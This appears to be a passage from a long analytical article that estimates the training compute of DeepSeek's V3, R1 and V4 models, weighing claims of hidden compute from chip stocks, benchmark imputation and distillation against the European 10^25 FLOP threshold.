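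5.3×10^6 × 4,000 × 37×10^9 × 8 = 6.3×10^21 FLOP

or about a hundredth of Epoch AI's figure. Over 101,000 GPU-hours, this works out at 1.7×10^13 FLOP/s per chip, a utilisation of 1.2% against the same peak for which Epoch AI had assumed 23%. So the operation count was about 100 times too high and the utilisation about 20 times too high. GPU-hours depend on the first divided by the second, which left an error of only about 5 in the hours for the first phase.

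The answers probably averaged more than 4,000 tokens, because they grew during training and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200. If the average were 12,000 tokens, the two errors would be factors of roughly 30 and 7 and would still mostly cancel.

Such low utilisation is surprising, and Epoch AI had dismissed even 5% as unrealistic. DeepSeek's description of the training makes it easier to believe. The model wrote 8,192 answers at a time on 512 chips, only 16 per chip, so the chips probably spent most of their time fetching parameters from memory. They may also have had to wait for the longest answers. Each round of 8,192 answers supplied 16 training steps, so the run had 650 rounds, each taking about 18 minutes. A single answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served the model to users.

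Epoch AI had said the batch size was its biggest source of uncertainty, but the only alternative it mentioned was 512 questions, which would have halved the estimate. Epoch AI was right that this stage cost much less than pre-training, but its estimate would have badly misled someone who needed the number of operations.

The disclosure covers the training that turned V3 into R1, but not the training of V3 itself or the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model. The hours are DeepSeek's own figures, as they were for V3.

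### DeepSeek's disclosures in 2026

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026 with a technical report, as ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* noted. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives no GPU-hours or training cost in its introduction, where the V3 report had its cost table, or in its pre-training section. DeepSeek did report that the larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and that V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. It named no datasets, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* called the team "relatively vague" about the training text.

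Outsiders can still count the operations, but without the hours they can't check the result against the hardware. Those hours would have been more informative than V3's, because DeepSeek described "notable instability challenges" in training V4. When training went wrong, the system returned to an earlier state and temporarily switched to a more stable method that took about 20% longer. DeepSeek wrote that these interruptions added negligible overhead overall, but it published no figures to support this.

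The missing detail matters more for V4-Pro than it did for V3:

6 × 49×10^9 × 33×10^12 = 9.7×10^24 FLOP

This estimate is 3% below the European threshold and excludes attention and post-training. Attention added 12% for V3. V4's newer attention method uses less compute on long passages, but even a quarter of that addition would bring V4-Pro to about 10^25 FLOP, so the model is probably over the threshold.

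## DeepSeek-V3: inferring hidden compute from chip stocks and test scores

Most people who doubted DeepSeek's figures for V3 argued that the company owned too many chips, or that the model was too good, for the reported 2.788 million GPU-hours to be all the compute involved. They did not dispute the arithmetic in DeepSeek's technical report. Their claims were about hidden compute, meaning compute that a developer allegedly used but did not report. These claims varied a great deal, and many of them don't conflict with the report.

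### Who claimed what

In November 2024, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote on Twitter that DeepSeek had over 50,000 Hopper GPUs. Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and H800. Two months later Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, reported that Wang thought DeepSeek couldn't discuss them because of US export controls. The US had restricted H100 exports to China in 2022, and Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the rules.

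SemiAnalysis then estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, but warned that not all of them were H100s. It counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were presumably H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. DeepSeek shared the GPUs with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two companies used them for trading, research and serving users as well as training. SemiAnalysis also estimated that the servers had cost $1.6 billion, or $32,000 per GPU. That is close to the market price of an H100, so the cost estimate was probably derived from the chip count and isn't independent evidence for it.

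The estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock changed as people repeated it. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* cited Patel's estimate that it was equivalent to 50,000 of the older A100s. In April 2025, a US House committee cited SemiAnalysis for a figure of at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, according to Claims Journal (2025). The committee may have added the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021.

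That June, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. The official wouldn't say whether the attempt had worked. Three other sources in the story, which NDTV ran as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, said that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". DeepSeek did not respond.

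In February 2026 another US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, the generation after Hopper, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond. Even if true, the claim concerns a later model than V3.

These people were making three different claims:

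| Claim | Who made it | Does it contradict the technical report? |
|---|---|---|
| The V3 run used more compute than DeepSeek reported | Sceptics whom Epoch AI answered without naming them | Yes |
| Developing V3 cost far more than the final run | Patel and colleagues, Interconnects, the investor Gavin Baker | No, because DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments |
| DeepSeek obtained chips against export rules | Wang, US officials | Only if it trained V3 on them, since it reported using H800s |

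SemiAnalysis called the $6 million figure "wrong", saying it covers only the GPU cost of pre-training and leaves out research and the cost of owning the hardware. DeepSeek had said much the same, except that its total also includes about $250,000 for the two later stages. Baker quoted DeepSeek's caveat and argued that a $6 million run was possible if a lab had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research.

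The export claim has little bearing on training compute. As SemiAnalysis noted, the H800 calculates as fast as the H100. If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on H100s, the faster links between those chips might have saved some GPU-hours, but the number of operations would have been the same.

Even DeepSeek's critics have used its figure. In a January 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), argued that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek to train efficiently. As evidence, he quoted an internal Nvidia document that put V3's full training at 2.788 million H800 hours. The quoted sentence appears word for word in DeepSeek's technical report, so Nvidia's staff probably copied it, and the document doesn't independently confirm the figure.

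### What a chip count can show

If DeepSeek had 50,000 GPUs for a whole year, it had

50,000 × 8,760 = 438 million GPU-hours

or 157 times the reported run. This is a cap on the GPU-hours available for everything the two companies did that year. It doesn't show how many of them went into V3. The 2,048 GPUs in the reported run were 4% of the alleged stock, and SemiAnalysis pointed out that all large AI companies own many more GPUs than they commit to a single run.

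The cap is lower when measured in operations, because an H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. If 30,000 of the GPUs were H20s, the whole stock matched the peak speed of about 24,500 H100s, enough for 77 such runs in a year. Some of the H20s may have arrived too late to be used for V3. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone could supply 175 million GPU-hours in a year, or 63 times the reported run.

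Even this smaller stock of chips is too large to rule out a larger run than DeepSeek reported. It could supply the 8.1 million GPU-hours that V3 would have needed to reach the European threshold, three times the reported figure, in 17 days. The chip count therefore shows that such a run was possible, but it isn't evidence that one happened.

### How much compute went into development

The experiments behind V3 must have used some of the other chips. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the experiments before pre-training took 2 to 4 times the reported compute. That makes the total 3 to 5 times the final run, somewhat above Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4. Developers commonly test ideas on thousands of small models, often with 1 to 7 billion parameters, before they risk a large run. The newsletter's author, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, said the team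 there trained about 1,000 models to settle the fine-tuning recipe for Tülu 3.

OpenAI's spending points to a higher ratio. Epoch AI used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It also estimated the inputs for the final runs of models released up to early 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, with 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The geometric middle of each range gives

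63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 = $390 million

At the same hourly price and 40% utilisation, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the other models add about $60 million. OpenAI therefore spent about 11 times as much on research and training compute as on the final runs. If every input were at the top of its range, the ratio would still be about 3.

Part of the difference from Cottier and colleagues' range arises because their ratio covers developing one model, while OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for abandoned projects and work on models it hadn't yet released. The total is also uncertain, because the investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of the year and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had spread some research costs over several years.

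Applied to V3, these ratios give:

| Basis | Multiple of the final run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported final run | 1 | 2.8 million |
| Cottier and colleagues' range | 1.2–4 | 3.3–11 million |
| Interconnects' estimate | 3–5 | 8.4–14 million |
| OpenAI's spending in 2024 | About 11 | 31 million |
| 20,000 H800s and H100s for a year | 63 | 175 million |
| 50,000 Hopper GPUs for a year | 157 | 438 million |

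Even with OpenAI's ratio, V3's development would have taken less than a fifth of the compute the H800s and H100s could supply in a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $61 million. Baker's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars could be right for everything DeepSeek had spent on research, including salaries and earlier models, but it seems too high for the compute behind V3 alone.

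If V3's development took four times the compute of the final run, the total would be about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. This wouldn't change V3's legal position, because the Commission doesn't count compute used for exploratory research.

### The argument from performance

Epoch AI wrote that people doubted V3's reported compute partly because the model did so much better on tests than others with similar resources. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, took about twice as much compute and scored significantly lower. Epoch AI replied that algorithms had improved. Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's design innovations, and DeepSeek may also have used better data.

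A rough calculation supports this reply. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4 each year, and wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the factor could be 10. DeepSeek released V3 eight months after Llama 3 70B. At those rates, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 2.5 to 4.6 in that time, so V3 could use half as much compute as Llama 3 70B and still be somewhat better.

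The comparison with the largest Llama 3 model is harder to explain. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version, released in July 2024, with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 11 times V3's pre-training compute, yet V3 beat it on many tests. Five months of progress at the same rates accounts for a factor of only 1.8 to 2.6, which leaves a factor of roughly 4 to 6 to be explained some other way.

Much of V3's efficiency advantage over Llama may come from Meta's choice of a dense model instead of a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also used outputs from a reasoning model in V3's post-training, which could raise mathematics and programming scores with little extra compute. Llama may also be a poor guide to what the best developers could do. Epoch AI thought V3 was about six months behind the leading US labs in efficiency, so V3 looks less unusual next to their models, whose compute is mostly secret.

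Hidden compute is a less convincing explanation, because anyone can check V3's active parameters from the released weights. If DeepSeek had used as much compute as Meta did for the 405-billion-parameter model, the extra operations would have had to come from more tokens:

3.8×10^25 / (6 × 37×10^9) = 1.7×10^14 tokens

That is 170 trillion tokens, more than 11 times the reported number. DeepSeek would have needed far more text than other developers reported using at the time, or many more passes through the same text, with each added pass improving the model less.

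### Benchmark imputation and its errors

Epoch AI developed a method, benchmark imputation, that estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It uses this method when a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation. It collects the scores of models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It then uses each curve to convert the new model's score into a compute estimate, and takes the median of these estimates.

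To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest and estimated the missing values. It did this for single models and for the whole Llama 3 family at once:

| Left out | True compute, FLOP | Estimate, FLOP | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
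| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to be useful for models about which outsiders know almost nothing, but the figure comes from only seven tests, two of them on the same model. In two of the five tests where the true value was below the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the estimate was above it, so the model would have been misclassified.

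The method overestimates efficient developers because a score reflects both the amount of compute and how well the developer used it. If a model gets twice as much out of each operation as the models behind the curve, it scores like one of them with twice its compute:

estimated compute ≈ true compute × relative efficiency

Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was still 4.6 times too high. Because algorithms keep improving, the method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models. Epoch AI therefore didn't use it on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models such as o1, whose scores may relate differently to training compute.

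The shape of the curve adds another error, because the curve is almost flat near the top of a benchmark, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. On a logistic curve, the most common S-shape, one extra point changes the logarithm of the compute estimate 2.8 times as much at a score of 90% as at 50%.

If imputation exaggerated V3's compute as much as V2's, it would turn 3.3×10^24 FLOP into 1.5×10^25. Someone who trusted the result would conclude that DeepSeek had hidden more than 10^25 FLOP, when the difference came from efficiency. The test can't rule out that DeepSeek hid compute for V2 as well, because the "true" value for V2 also depends on the company's own token count. But the method also overestimated Llama 3 70B by a factor of 3.2, and nobody accuses Meta of hiding compute, so an error of this size is weak evidence of concealment.

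### Distillation as uncounted compute

DeepSeek could also have benefited from another developer's compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, the teacher. The new model gains from the teacher's training without repeating it.

DeepSeek disclosed one case, in which it used outputs from its R1 series of reasoning models in V3's post-training. The finished R1 didn't exist yet, since DeepSeek built it from V3, but earlier models in the series did. Interconnects identified one of them, R1-Lite, as an input whose compute is missing from the reported total. The omission is probably small. If producing R1-Lite and its outputs took as many GPU-hours as later turning V3 into R1 (147,000), it would add about 5% to V3's total.

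The more serious allegation is that DeepSeek distilled American models. When R1 came out, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic made their own accusations against Chinese companies in early 2026, and the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns that April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

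In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, alleging in a joint advisory that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and that DeepSeek had used such data to train V3 and R1. They called V3's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. But they gave no cost estimate of their own, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out.

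China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. In the supplementary material to its 2025 *Nature* paper, though, DeepSeek had written that it did not deliberately train V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that some web pages it collected contained them.

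Of the models that SecureWorld lists as ones the agencies accused DeepSeek of targeting, only the GPT-4 variants are old enough to have contributed to the original V3, released in December 2024. The others, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after that release, though they could have helped with later updates to V3 and R1.

The direct cost of the data would also have been modest. Suppose that DeepSeek bought 10 billion tokens at $60 per million, the price of o1's output in January 2025. It would have paid $600,000, or 11% of V3's reported cost. If the teacher had 280 billion active parameters, the leaked number for GPT-4, generating those tokens would have taken

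2 × 280×10^9 × 10×10^9 = 5.6×10^21 FLOP

which is less than 0.2% of V3's pre-training compute. Distillation only becomes a large source of hidden compute if one includes the teacher's own training. GPT-4's estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP is more than five times V3's total, but OpenAI spent it to build a product with many other uses, and there is no obvious way to decide what share to assign to DeepSeek. The Commission avoids the problem by excluding a parent model's training from the legal total.
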